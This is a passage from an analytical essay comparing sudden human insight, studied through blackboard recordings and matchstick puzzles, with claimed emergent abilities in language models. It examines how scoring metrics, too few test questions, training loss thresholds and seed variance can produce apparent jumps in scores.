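Tabatabaeian and colleagues also built a mathematical model in which understanding, *U*, runs from 0 for total misconception to 1 for perfect understanding. Apart from random noise, it changes according to

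d*U*/d*t* = *γ*(1 − *U*)² / (0.1² + (1 − *U*)²) − *U*(1 − *U*).

The first term represents the drive to find new ideas and the second the tendency to stick with old ones. As the drive *γ* increases, the confused state weakens, and at *γ* = 0.26 it disappears. Its recovery rate falls from about 0.78 at *γ* = 0.1 to about 0.19 at *γ* = 0.25, so its variance should roughly quadruple. Over the same range, its *U* rises from about 0.11 to about 0.42, so even in this model understanding improves a good deal before the leap.

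In the model, a simulated mathematician's understanding determines how likely they are to move from one inscription to another. Average surprisal was 0.86 just before an insight, compared with 0.75 at other times. This shows that a weakening state can make visible behaviour less predictable. But the weakening and the leap are built into the model, and Tabatabaeian and colleagues say they did not intend it as a realistic account of the psychology, so the result is not evidence that real insights happen this way.

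*Mathematical insights as novel connections* (Tabatabaeian, Deluna and colleagues, 2022), an earlier analysis of the same recordings, found that only 3.5 per cent of interactions with the board in the minute before an insight introduced a new inscription, compared with 7.4 per cent away from insights. The mathematicians, who were completing their doctorates, were mostly making new connections between things they had already written. Surprisal was also higher around insights, but this is not an independent replication because the recordings are the same. In the same analysis, surprisal calculated from everything earlier in the session rose steadily throughout, whether or not an insight was near. This rise largely disappeared when surprisal was calculated with the 60-second window.

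### A weaker state or a wider search?

A simpler explanation for unpredictable behaviour is that people who are getting nowhere may decide to try something different, and some of what they try will work. Tabatabaeian and colleagues consider this possibility. Scientific American's *Scientists See 'Eureka' Moments in Mathematicians' Chalkboard Writings* also reports that it is unclear whether a half-formed idea led the mathematicians to make new connections or frustration led them to search more widely. The physicist Cristopher Moore, who was not involved, suggested combining the method with detailed interviews about what the mathematicians were thinking.

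A rise in variability alone cannot show that the old way of seeing the problem has weakened, because stronger noise can cause the same rise. In the formulas for slowing recovery, variance equals *σ*²/(2*r*), where *σ* is the strength of the noise and *r* is the recovery rate. Variance grows tenfold if the recovery rate falls from 1 to 0.1, or if the rate stays at 1 and the noise becomes about 3.2 times as strong. A solver who deliberately tries more varied ideas is more like the second case. Autocorrelation can distinguish the two cases because, at a lag of 1, it rises from 0.37 to 0.90 in the first but stays at 0.37 in the second.

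Surprisal measures unpredictability, not recovery. The second measure in the gear experiment comes closer to measuring recovery, since slow fluctuations should become more prominent when recovery slows. But they might also become more prominent when a person lingers on each part of the picture while considering a new method.

A more direct test would be to disturb solvers and time their recovery. An experimenter could briefly highlight the plus sign in a matchstick puzzle and measure how long the solver's gaze takes to return to its usual pattern. If the old assumption is weakening, the return should take longer as the insight approaches. A solver who is only searching more widely might look at the plus sign more often without staying there longer.

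### Speech during matchstick puzzles

Using a computer to analyse what people say makes much larger samples possible. Nasvytis and Fan (2026), in *Leveraging Speech to Identify Signatures of Insight and Transfer in Problem Solving*, asked 189 people to think aloud while attempting five matchstick puzzles. Some people got puzzles that all depended on the same kind of move, while others got puzzles that each depended on a different kind. A language model labelled each remark by its role, such as proposing a move or recognising a type of problem.

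Nasvytis and Fan treated the first puzzle each person solved as the likely moment of restructuring and compared it with the puzzles that person had failed earlier. During the first success, people talked for 4 to 6 percentage points more of the time and considered about two fewer distinct moves. This suggests a narrower search, whereas the mathematicians' behaviour became more varied before an insight.

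The two results may not conflict, because the comparison averages over each whole attempt and would miss a search that widened before the key idea and narrowed afterwards. The number of moves is also hard to interpret, because failed attempts always lasted the full four minutes, while successful ones ended with the correct answer and so often gave people less time to propose moves. The first success was also not necessarily an insight, since some puzzles only required changing a numeral and people solved 81 per cent of the easiest type.

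The experiment provides good evidence of a lasting change. After their first success, people who kept getting the same kind of puzzle solved 84 per cent of the remaining ones, compared with 44 per cent for those who got different kinds. They also named the type of puzzle more often, although such remarks rose only from 0.3 to 2.1 per cent of what they said. A new stable state should last like this, but so should anything a person learns, suddenly or gradually.

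### Missed insights and false alarms

The blackboard study dates each insight to when someone announces it. Putting an idea into words takes time, so some of the unusual connections recorded before the announcement may have come after the mathematician first had the idea. A delay of a few seconds could not explain a rise that began two minutes earlier, but it could exaggerate the final part of that rise. The mathematicians probably also had insights they did not announce. The analysis would treat the minutes around these as ordinary, which could make a real effect look smaller.

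Some insights may give no warning. A run of random pushes in the same direction can carry the ball out of a hollow that has not become any shallower. The recovery rate then stays the same, so the formulas give no reason to expect autocorrelation or variance to rise beforehand. *Anticipating regime shifts in gene expression* (2015) simulates a gene that switches between two levels of activity. It distinguishes random switches from those in which the old state disappears, and notes a debate about whether warning signs can predict the random ones.

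Insight could work the same way. Tabatabaeian and colleagues suggest that mathematicians may discover connections by accident as their hands and eyes move across the board. A lucky glance could produce a sudden and lasting restructuring without any earlier loss of stability, so an insight that came without warning signs could still be sudden and real. But if supporters of the phase-transition account attribute every such insight to chance, none could count as evidence against the account.

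Warning signs can also appear when no transition is coming. *Illusions of Criticality* (2024) shows mathematically that variance can rise and recovery can slow in a system with no tipping point if its parts temporarily amplify one another's disturbances. *Early warning signs of critical transitions* (2023) finds that variance can rise by chance when the noise includes occasional very large shocks. Sometimes the signs reverse. If a hollow becomes steeper before a switch, recovery speeds up and variance and autocorrelation fall, as *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (2019) describes.

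A warning sign that is clear on average may not be useful in a single case. In *A mathematical framework for critical transitions* (2011), autocorrelation rose visibly before a transition when averaged over 10,000 simulated runs, but in individual runs it fluctuated so rapidly that it was difficult to interpret. The blackboard result is also an average, taken over 24 insights. Even a correct warning may not indicate which way the change will go. *A complex systems approach to the study of change in psychotherapy* reports that researchers have found that periods of greater fluctuation during treatment for depression can precede sudden deterioration as well as sudden improvement.

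Tabatabaeian and colleagues compare average surprisal near insights and away from them, but do not count how often surprisal rises without an insight following. Because insights are rare, false alarms could easily outnumber correct ones. The 12 sessions lasted 245 minutes in total, and about 24 of those minutes immediately preceded an insight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an alarm went off in 60 per cent of these minutes and 30 per cent of the others. It would correctly anticipate about 14 insights but also go off in about 66 other minutes, so more than four in five alarms would be false. Tabatabaeian told Scientific American that computers might one day use such signals to avoid interrupting someone on the verge of a breakthrough, but a computer relying on this alarm would usually hold back interruptions when no breakthrough was near.

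## How much of a jump is produced by the way it is scored?

Experiments on human insight usually record each attempt once, in one way. With a language model, researchers can save the answers and rescore them by a different rule. If a jump disappears when only the scoring rule changes, the original rule produced it.

The disputed jumps come mainly from comparing models of different sizes. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of examples, many of them from BIG-Bench, a set of more than 200 tests written by many contributors. One test covers three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. Scores for OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training computation, then rose sharply at 13 billion weights. Scores for Google's LaMDA models followed the same pattern but did not rise until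 68 billion. BIG-Bench's contributors called this pattern "breakthrough" behaviour.

Wei and colleagues sorted 210 BIG-Bench tests by hand to find out how common the pattern was. They listed 67 on which scores stayed near chance up to some model size and then rose well above chance, and 58 on which scores improved smoothly. On most of the others, either no model beat chance or the results followed no clear trend. No kind of task was especially likely to show a jump. Arithmetic and mathematics, which had supplied some of the earliest examples, had a relatively low share of tests with jumps.

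### Exact match on a long answer

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that the models behind these curves improve steadily and that the metric turns the improvement into a jump. Their argument starts from the observation that a model's loss tends to fall smoothly as the model grows. Suppose the loss per token is

*L* = (*c*/*N*)^*a*,

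where *N* is the number of weights and *c* and *a* are positive constants. Since the loss is −ln *p*, the probability of getting one token right is

*p* = exp(−(*c*/*N*)^*a*).

Exact match gives a point only if every token is right. If the answer has *k* tokens and a mistake on one doesn't affect the others, the chance of a point is

*p*^*k* = exp(−*k*(*c*/*N*)^*a*).

For a ten-token answer, a token accuracy of 0.70 gives an exact-match score of 3 per cent, 0.90 gives 35 per cent, and 0.99 gives 90 per cent. A model that gets seven tokens in ten right therefore looks almost incapable of the task.

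An alternative metric is token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. It is roughly *k*(1 − *p*), so it falls linearly as token accuracy rises. The table compares the two metrics for ten-token answers, using invented values in which the loss halves each time the model size quadruples (*a* = 0.5).

| Weights | Loss per token | Token accuracy | Wrong tokens out of 10 | Exact match |
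|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.8 | 45% | 5.5 | 0.03% |
| 400 million | 0.4 | 67% | 3.3 | 2% |
| 1.6 billion | 0.2 | 82% | 1.8 | 14% |
| 6.4 billion | 0.1 | 90% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 26 billion | 0.05 | 95% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 102 billion | 0.025 | 98% | 0.2 | 78% |

A researcher who tested only the two smallest models and the largest would see exact-match scores of 0, 2 and 78 per cent, which would look like a sudden new ability. For the same models, the number of wrong tokens would fall from 5.5 to 3.3 to 0.2.

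Under this formula, a longer answer delays the rise but does not make it steeper on the logarithmic size axis that such graphs normally use. The exact-match curve for *k* tokens has the same shape as the curve for one token, but a model must be *k*^(1/*a*) times as large to reach the same score. In the table, that factor is 100 for ten tokens, so a 10-billion-weight model gets 45 per cent of whole answers right, while a 100-million-weight model gets 45 per cent of single tokens right. Exact match therefore explains a long run of near-zero scores better than it explains a steep climb. The steepness depends on *a*, and gaps between the tested sizes can exaggerate it.

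The formula fits the three-digit addition scores of 1, 8 and 80 per cent that Krakauer and colleagues quote. Wei and colleagues list the smallest of the three models as having 6.7 billion weights. Between that model and the 13-billion one, −ln(score) falls from 4.61 to 2.53, which implies that *a* is about 0.91. With that value, the formula predicts a score of 79 per cent at 175 billion weights. The close agreement is partly luck, because the two lower scores are rounded and their unrounded values could give predictions from about 68 to 88 per cent. Still, steady improvement would produce about the same apparent leap from 8 to 80 per cent.

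Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not independent. A model that mishandles carrying, for example, may get several digits of the same sum wrong. Exact match would then be higher than the formula predicts, because the mistakes would fall in fewer answers. With a token accuracy of 0.90, exact match could reach 90 per cent if every wrong answer had every token wrong. The formula also treats all tokens as equally difficult, which is least plausible when an answer combines several skills that the model learns at different rates.

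### Too few questions

A model with a low success rate can score zero on a short test. If it answers 0.1 per cent of questions correctly, it has about a 90 per cent chance (0.999^100) of getting none of 100 questions right. With 10,000 questions, it would get about ten right on average, and the chance of a zero would be less than one in 10,000. The smallest model in the table would get about one question in 3,000 right on average.

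Some of the tests behind the claims of emergence are very short. Wei and colleagues note that the BIG-Bench test of logical arguments has only 32 questions. Each question is worth about 3 percentage points, so a single lucky guess can look like progress.

### Rescoring the same answers

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation by giving two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems to GPT-3 models of four sizes, from 350 million to 175 billion weights. When the answers were four or five digits long, accuracy jumped as the models got larger, but edit distance on the same answers improved steadily. They then generated more questions and found that even the smaller models were right more often than chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as the answers grew longer, as *p*^*k* predicts.

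This is good evidence that exact-match scoring produced much of the arithmetic jump, since the models' answers did not change between scorings. It is weaker evidence that the underlying improvement was smooth. There are only four data points, and the largest model is 26 times the size of the next, so the curve could easily bend between those two sizes without the data showing it.

Most of the other models were private, so Schaeffer and colleagues relied on their published BIG-Bench scores. To find possible jumps, they divided the difference between the best and worst scores by the square root of the median squared change from one model size to the next. The result is positive if the best score comes from a larger model than the worst. From the smallest model to the largest, scores of 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 give 4, while scores of 1, 2, 1, 2 and 40 give 39. High values appeared under at most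 five of the test designers' 39 preferred metrics. More than 92 per cent of the jumps that Wei had identified by hand involved either exact match or multiple-choice accuracy.

The 92 per cent figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all the tests used those two metrics. If that share was also 92 per cent, the same figure would appear even if the choice of metric made no difference. Schaeffer and colleagues partly answer this by noting that BIG-Bench often applies several metrics to one test, and the jumps do not appear under the others. They also warn that some jumps may be due to chance. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tests, about 40 metrics per test and about 10 families of models. They put the number of combinations at around a million, though these figures multiply to about 88,000. Either number is large enough for some curves to look abrupt by chance.

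Researchers have also created jumps on purpose in networks that work with images. As networks that compress and then reconstruct pictures grew, their average error fell smoothly, but the share of pictures with an error below a chosen cutoff jumped. Networks that classify handwritten characters showed a similar jump when they were scored on getting every character in a group right. These experiments show that the choice of metric alone can produce a jump, but not how many of the jumps in language models arose that way.

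### Multiple choice and misleading smoothness

Jumps on multiple-choice tests need a different explanation, because a model only has to give the correct option a higher probability than the others, not get a long string of tokens right. When a small increase takes that probability above that of every other option, the score on the question changes from 0 to 1. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proves more generally that a score with a cutoff can jump even when every step in the underlying confidence is arbitrarily small.

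However, a test score is an average over many questions. If models start answering different questions correctly at different sizes, the average rises gradually, as it would for ten learners who jump at different times. The average jumps only if models start answering many questions correctly within the same range of sizes, and the cutoff alone does not explain why they would. Wei and colleagues likewise argue that the lack of partial credit is "at best an incomplete explanation", because many of the jumps occur on classification tasks.

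Schaeffer and colleagues rescored some of LaMDA's multiple-choice jumps with the Brier score, a continuous measure of error, and the jumps disappeared. For one question the Brier score is

Σ (*y*ⱼ − *q*ⱼ)²,

where *q*ⱼ is the probability the model gives to option *j*, and *y*ⱼ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better. With four options, a model that always gives each one a probability of 0.25 scores 0.75.

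A model can lower its Brier score without learning any answers. Suppose that on every question it gives one of four options, chosen at random, a probability of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each. Its average Brier score is 1.02. If a larger model gives all four options equal probability, the score improves to 0.75. On a graph this would look like steady progress, even though neither model does better than chance at picking the right answer.

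On three of the multiple-choice tasks where LaMDA's accuracy jumped, Wei and colleagues found that the loss on the correct option fell well before accuracy rose, but the loss on the incorrect options fell too. They attribute the shared fall to larger models giving less extreme probabilities. The two losses separated only at a certain model size, and accuracy rose substantially around that size. A falling Brier score or loss on a multiple-choice test is therefore weaker evidence of gradual learning than a falling edit distance on arithmetic.

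Metrics that give partial credit can also make a small improvement look like a jump. Wei and colleagues used such metrics to rescore three tests on which models write their own answers, and the jumps remained. But Schaeffer and colleagues show that two of those metrics, BLEU and ROUGE, can change sharply when token accuracy changes only a little. BLEU compares sequences of up to four words and multiplies the results, so a perfect three-word answer can score zero because it contains no four-word sequence.

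### Is partial credit worth anything?

Wei answered the criticism in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* by arguing that exact match is often what people care about. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but it is useless, and any rule for giving it partial credit would be arbitrary.

The same is true of long chains of reasoning, in which one wrong step can ruin the result. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* compares this to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete jumps gradually higher with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply once the jumps are close to a metre high.

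Both replies are arguments that the jump matters to users. Someone choosing a model may reasonably care only whether the sums are right. But a comparison with insight concerns what happened in the learner, and the athlete in the example can clear the hurdle without a new technique. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it improves continuously under a finer metric. The answer depends on whether "emergent" describes what a model is useful for or how it changed.

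Wei's other replies are more directly about the learner. On a BIG-Bench test that involves the phonetic alphabet, the loss bends sharply around the model size where the score jumps, so exact match cannot be the whole explanation. He also points to tasks on which performance gets worse over several model sizes and then suddenly improves. Under Schaeffer and colleagues' formula, a higher token accuracy always gives a higher score, so exact match could not turn steady progress into a decline.

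Some thresholds follow from a network's design. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer can solve at a given level of difficulty only if it has enough layers. Layers come in whole numbers, so adding one can make a previously impossible task possible. The paper calls this a strong counterargument to the idea that emergence is a mirage. It does refute the claim that all emergence is a mirage, but Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly say they are not claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities, only that some reported cases are products of the analysis.

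### A threshold in the training loss

A model's size is also an unreliable guide to how much it has learned. Wei and colleagues list 14 BIG-Bench tests on which a version of Google's PaLM with 62 billion weights beat chance, while the larger GPT-3 (175 billion) and LaMDA (137 billion) did not. Better training data may be one reason.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) plotted ability against pretraining loss, the average loss on the general text from which a model learns. They trained more than 30 models, with between 300 million and 32 billion weights, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested each on 12 sets of questions. Models with the same loss had nearly the same scores, whatever their size.

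On eight of the sets, scores improved from the beginning as the loss fell. On the other four, scores did not rise above the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. These four were MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects; C-Eval, a similar collection in Chinese; and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. Unfamiliarity with multiple-choice exams probably does not explain the delay on MMLU, because RACE, a reading test with a similar format, showed no delay. Du and colleagues suggest that the four sets are simply harder.

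To test whether the metric caused the jump, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with the probability of the correct option and with the Brier score, where lower is better. The probability stayed at the level of guessing until the same threshold and then rose. The Brier score fell earlier, but only towards 0.75, the value for a model that spreads its probability evenly over four options, and dropped below that value only after the threshold. This is the best evidence against a purely metric-based explanation, because it separates learning the answers from becoming less overconfident. It does not extend to the word problems, which they scored only by exact match, the metric most open to Schaeffer's criticism.

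What Du and colleagues found is a bend, however, and not a leap. They describe the score, measured relative to guessing, as

score = *f*(*L*) if *L* < *η*, and 0 otherwise,

where *L* is the pretraining loss, *η* is the threshold, and *f* increases as the loss falls. Nothing in this definition requires *f* to start well above zero, and in their experiments MMLU accuracy climbed gradually after the threshold. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) takes the result to mean that the "sharpness" of an improvement comes partly from crossing a critical loss. The experiments support a sharp start to the improvement more than a fast one.

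A gradual rise in scores can easily look like a sudden jump when few model sizes are tested. In Wei and colleagues' graph of MMLU, the Chinchilla family goes from 7 billion weights to 70 billion and the Gopher family from 7 billion to 280 billion, with nothing in between. The smaller models score about 25 per cent, the level of guessing, and the larger ones score far more. Even if scores had begun to climb slowly just above 7 billion weights, the graph would show a steep line.

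The threshold of 2.2 also depends on the training text and on how a program divides it into tokens, because both affect the loss. Du and colleagues therefore caution that loss values from models trained on different text are not directly comparable.

### Why scores remain hard to forecast

If jumps came only from the metric, researchers should be able to predict them. They could measure the loss in small models, extend its smooth curve, and calculate a larger model's exact-match score. As of 2023, Wei had seen no substantial evidence that this worked. He and his colleagues had found that the loss improved on six BIG-Bench tests while the usual scores were still near chance, but they could not use this to predict when the scores would rise.

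People have also misjudged why scores stay flat as models grow. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the model's design or training objective was the cause, and suggested a network that reads text in both directions. PaLM later beat chance with 540 billion weights and without that change.

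Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they depend on the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 0.30 and the others 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20, so it answers correctly. A larger model gives the right option 0.40 but one wrong option 0.45, so it answers incorrectly. The loss on the right option improves from 1.20 to 0.92, but the score falls from 1 to 0. In a 2024 follow-up, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer and co-authors identified this as a main reason why smooth losses do not give reliable forecasts. A forecaster also has to predict how probability will shift among particular wrong options.

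Lourie, Hu and Cho were similarly pessimistic in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), which reanalysed existing results and found that performance scaled predictably in only 39 per cent of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. This undermines the hope that a better metric will always reveal a simple smooth curve. Poor predictability does not by itself mean that a model changes abruptly, however, since noise and irregular gradual change also make performance hard to predict.

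Barez and colleagues describe a different approach by Snell and co-authors, who gave small models extra training on the task of interest. This made the ability appear in weaker models than usual. The researchers measured how this shift depended on the amount of extra training data, and used the result to predict whether the ability would appear without the extra training in models trained with up to four times as much computation. This gives useful warning, but over a limited range, since the largest PaLM model used almost nine times as much computation as the next largest.

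### Sharp changes under a smooth curve

A finer metric can also hide a sudden change by averaging it with many other changes, as the average training loss does. Similarly, an index that combines many tests can rise steadily even if the score on a different test jumps each year.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that the loss of its small models fell smoothly during training, but the text they produced changed within a narrow stretch. The average length of their correctly spelled words rose from about 1.5 characters to 2.5, and the variety of incorrect words grew and then collapsed. None of these measures is all-or-nothing. The results are averages over five seeds, but averaging could not have created the abruptness. The paper treats the agreement between its measures as support for a phase transition, but they all describe the same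 generated text, so they would tend to change together even if the cause were simpler. Other experiments have found training runs that fall into two clusters even on a continuous measure, which a cutoff in the scoring cannot explain.

Psychologists also score matchstick puzzles by exact match, so the abrupt change from unsolved to solved does not show how the solver's view of the puzzle changed. Similarly, if a model's jump in arithmetic disappears when its answers are scored by edit distance, the exact-match score is no longer evidence that the model suddenly found a new method. The model may still have switched methods, gradually or abruptly, while its edit distance improved at a constant rate.

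## When an ability appears in larger models, does any single learner acquire it suddenly?

Each point on a graph of scores against model size is a different network, so a jump in the graph does not show that any single model improved suddenly, even if the jump still appears under a different metric.

Studies of child development can have the same weakness. A psychologist might test a group of four-year-olds and a group of eight-year-olds on whether pouring juice into a narrow glass changes the amount. The results could show that older children understand this better, but not whether any child came to understand it overnight or over two years. Comparisons between models are even weaker evidence of how a single learner changes, because a four-year-old does grow into an eight-year-old, while a finished network with 13 billion weights does not grow into one with 175 billion.

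Researchers often use the same seed for every model size, but the starting weights it produces have no meaningful relation between sizes, as Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. The seed only fixes a sequence of random numbers, and a larger network needs more of them and uses them in different places.

A curve of final scores across models, unlike an average over learners, can rise faster than any single learner's score did. If one network climbs steadily to 5 per cent over its whole training, and a larger one climbs steadily to 80 per cent, the line between their final scores may be very steep even though neither network improved quickly.

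### Hundreds of runs at each size

Most scaling curves rest on one run per size, because large models are expensive to train. Zhao and colleagues used networks small enough to train hundreds of times. For each size, they trained 200 networks on addition or 250 on counting, varying only the seed. The addition task put the digits of the answer in reverse order and added marks to show which digits belong together. Those networks trained on lengths of up to 35 and were tested on a length of 40. The counting task was to count from one number to another, with training on sequences of up to 30 and testing on sequences of 60.

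At many sizes, the scores fell into two clusters, one for networks that did well on the longer problems and one for those that did not. A researcher who followed a single seed across sizes could therefore get almost any kind of curve. On the counting task, seed 93 gave the most abrupt rise and seed 205 the steadiest, with the same data and training settings.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, every run ends with a score of either 0 or 90, and larger networks score 90 more often.

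| Network | Runs that succeed | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 20% | 18 | 0 |
| Medium | 40% | 36 | 0 |
| Large | 60% | 54 | 90 |

The average score rises by 18 points at each step, but the score of a typical run jumps from 0 to 90. A researcher who trains one network of each size has a 48 per cent chance of seeing a single clean jump of this kind, and a 28 per cent chance of seeing some network score 0 after a smaller one scored 90.

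The real addition results followed much the same pattern. As the networks became wider or deeper, the most common score jumped at a certain size, while the average score rose more gradually. The share of runs that scored above 20 per cent and the average score of those runs also rose more gradually, except between two and three layers.

Exact match can exaggerate differences, so Zhao and colleagues also used a continuous measure. For each problem, they took the highest loss on any token of the correct answer, then averaged these values over problems. They used the highest loss because mistakes are rare, and averaging over all the tokens would hide them. At the sizes where exact-match scores formed two clusters, the addition networks also formed two clusters on this measure. The unsuccessful counting networks were more spread out but still formed a visible bump. A cutoff in the scoring therefore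 cannot be the whole cause of the clusters.

The clusters themselves appeared abruptly. The smallest networks all failed on longer sums, but with three layers, or two attention heads per layer, some runs were highly successful. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the minimum capacity for the task. Counting also required a minimum number of layers. Single-layer networks were nearly perfect at the lengths they had practised, but none could count past them, however wide the network was.

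Success only became typical at sizes larger than the minimum, so someone who trains one network per size will tend to overestimate the minimum. Even with five runs per size, if each run has a one in five chance of success, all five will fail about a third of the time, and the ability will seem to be beyond networks of that size.

This result doesn't fit either side of the dispute about emergent abilities very well. The difference between success and failure is real, contrary to a purely metric-based explanation, but the ability may become learnable at a different size from the one where the curve leaps. Chance may also explain some of the curves that fall before they rise, which Wei used to argue against the metric-based explanation. As the counting networks became wider, their average accuracy fell and then recovered. Among the runs that scored above 50 per cent, accuracy improved throughout,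 so the average dipped because a smaller share of runs succeeded.

Psychologists also use two clusters of scores as one sign of a sudden change in developmental stage. But Zhao and colleagues' clusters consist of different networks at the end of their training. A network in the upper cluster could have reached the same final score suddenly or gradually.

### Exam questions and English grammar

Zhao and colleagues could not afford to train a large language model from scratch many times, so they started from trained models in the Qwen2.5 family. They replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer with random ones, then resumed training on a mixture of news text and exam questions from the MMLU collection. They repeated this with 80 different sets of random weights.

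When MMLU made up 5 per cent of the mixture, most copies of the model with half a billion weights scored close to zero. With 10 per cent MMLU, they split into two clusters, one near zero and one at 25 per cent or above. With more than 20 per cent MMLU, all of them scored around 25 per cent or better. A model with 1.5 billion weights scored in the upper cluster every time with only 10 per cent MMLU.

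Since guessing among four options gives 25 per cent, a score near zero means that the model failed to give a valid answer. The clusters mainly separate models that had learned to answer in the required form from models that had not, and learning the form is a smaller achievement than knowing the answers. The 80 runs were also less independent than 80 runs trained from scratch, because most of each network kept what it had learned in its original training. The clusters did persist under a different metric, as the smaller model's loss on MMLU was also bimodal (*P* < 0.001), while the losses on the training text had a single smooth peak.

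A third task, turning statements into questions, is more like a problem with a tempting wrong approach. English speakers turn "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into a question by moving "does" to the front. Two rules would produce this result. One moves the first auxiliary verb in the sentence, and the other moves the auxiliary verb that belongs to the main clause. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the first rule gives the ungrammatical "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" and the second gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?"

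All the questions in the training data fitted both rules. The data also included sentences that the networks only had to copy, and the grammatical structure of these sentences favoured one rule or the other. Zhao and colleagues then tested 80 seeds on sentences for which the two rules give different answers. A network following the main-clause rule would score 100 per cent, and one following the first-verb rule would score 0. When 90 per cent of the copied sentences favoured the main-clause rule, networks with three layers scored around 70 per cent, which means they applied neither rule consistently. Most networks with six layers scored 100 per cent, but some scored 0.

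The extra layers made the networks more consistent, and chance influenced which rule they settled on. Some networks adopted the first-verb rule even when all the copied sentences favoured the other rule. The two clusters therefore differ in how the networks handled the task, which is closer to restructuring than a difference in accuracy alone would be. But a final score of 100 per cent does not show whether a network first relied on the wrong rule and then dropped it, or built up the right one from the start.

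### Bringing an ability to smaller models

The size at which an ability appears also depends on what the models were trained on. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested saved checkpoints of OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion weights on MMLU, the GSM8K word problems, a set of common-sense questions and a test of whether sentences are grammatical. The 3-billion model scored at or near chance on all four throughout its training, while the two larger models scored above chance by the end of theirs. The researchers then finetuned the checkpoints by training them further on examples of the task. After finetuning, the ability appeared in weaker models, and with more examples it appeared in still weaker ones.

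They described the shift with a formula,

score = *A* · max(*E* − *L*, 0) + *B*,

where *L* is the pretraining loss, *B* is the score from guessing and *A* is the rate of improvement. *E* is the loss at which scores start to rise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *E* is 1.8 without finetuning and 2.0 with it. A model with a loss of 1.9 is then on the flat part of the curve at first and on the rising part after finetuning, although it is no larger than it was.

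To forecast where an ability would appear without finetuning, Snell and colleagues extrapolated *E* to the handful of examples that a prompt normally contains. Their estimate was within 0.1 nats of the true point on all four tests. On MMLU and GSM8K, they could make the forecast using models trained with about a quarter of the computation at which the ability appeared, but on the other two tests they needed models trained with about half. They also estimated that Meta's Llama 2 models would start to solve a difficult set of programming problems at around 325 billion weights (range 250 to 500 billion). They could not check this, because the largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion.

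A flat score in a small model is therefore poor evidence that the model is too small for the task. The model may just have seen too little relevant text. Snell and colleagues say finetuning might speed up a change that would otherwise need more training, or bring out an ability the model already has. A hint in a matchstick experiment leaves a similar uncertainty, because a solver who succeeds after being told that operators can change may already have had most of the solution.

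Some of the improvement is also trivial. A model that always gives the most common answer from the GSM8K training set gets 2.6 per cent of the test questions right. Snell and colleagues allow for such gains by letting finetuning raise the starting level *B*. The formula describes a bend, like the threshold Du and colleagues found, and the bend does not become a sudden jump when it moves to a smaller model.

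### Do large models retrace the steps of small ones?

There is good reason to think that comparing models of different sizes reveals something about how a single model learns. A large model starts training with a high loss, which then falls through all the levels at which smaller models finish. If ability depends only on loss, a graph of finished models' ability against their loss also shows how each large model's ability changed during training.

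Several experiments support this. Du and colleagues found that models with the same loss had nearly the same scores, whatever their size. Snell and colleagues found this too, even after finetuning. Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) followed Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 175 billion weights, through training in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*. On 74 multiple-choice tests from BIG-Bench, small and large models did about equally well once they reached the same loss.

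Models also acquire skills in a similar order. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, gave models from four families 91 simple tasks, such as copying a word, making it plural or translating it, and recorded when each model first passed a fixed accuracy on each task. The order of the tasks agreed closely across 45 pairs of models, with an average correlation of 0.81, and a task that combined two skills usually came no earlier than the separate skills. The agreement was much weaker when the researchers set the pass mark relative to each model's own best score. The method also records only when a model passed the mark, which can happen during gradual improvement.

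If large models retrace the path of small ones, we can study that path in a single model. Xia and colleagues tracked accuracy during the training of individual models on six tests where it had jumped from one finished model to another. Within each model's training, accuracy fluctuated a good deal but grew smoothly overall. Across the six tests as a group, it began to improve markedly at a loss of about 2.08. The jumps and the smooth growth are compatible because a single model's checkpoints fill in the gaps between model sizes.

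A test of logical deduction shows a similar pattern. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) tracks a model with 2.8 billion weights from the Pythia family, whose developers released many checkpoints from each training run. The model scored 0 per cent up to step 10,000, 24 per cent at step 50,000 and 50 per cent at the end, step 143,000. The ability came late, but developed over most of the training.

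The objection is partly right, but it does not show that a single model acquires an ability suddenly. When researchers track individual models, their scores on a whole test mostly rise gradually.

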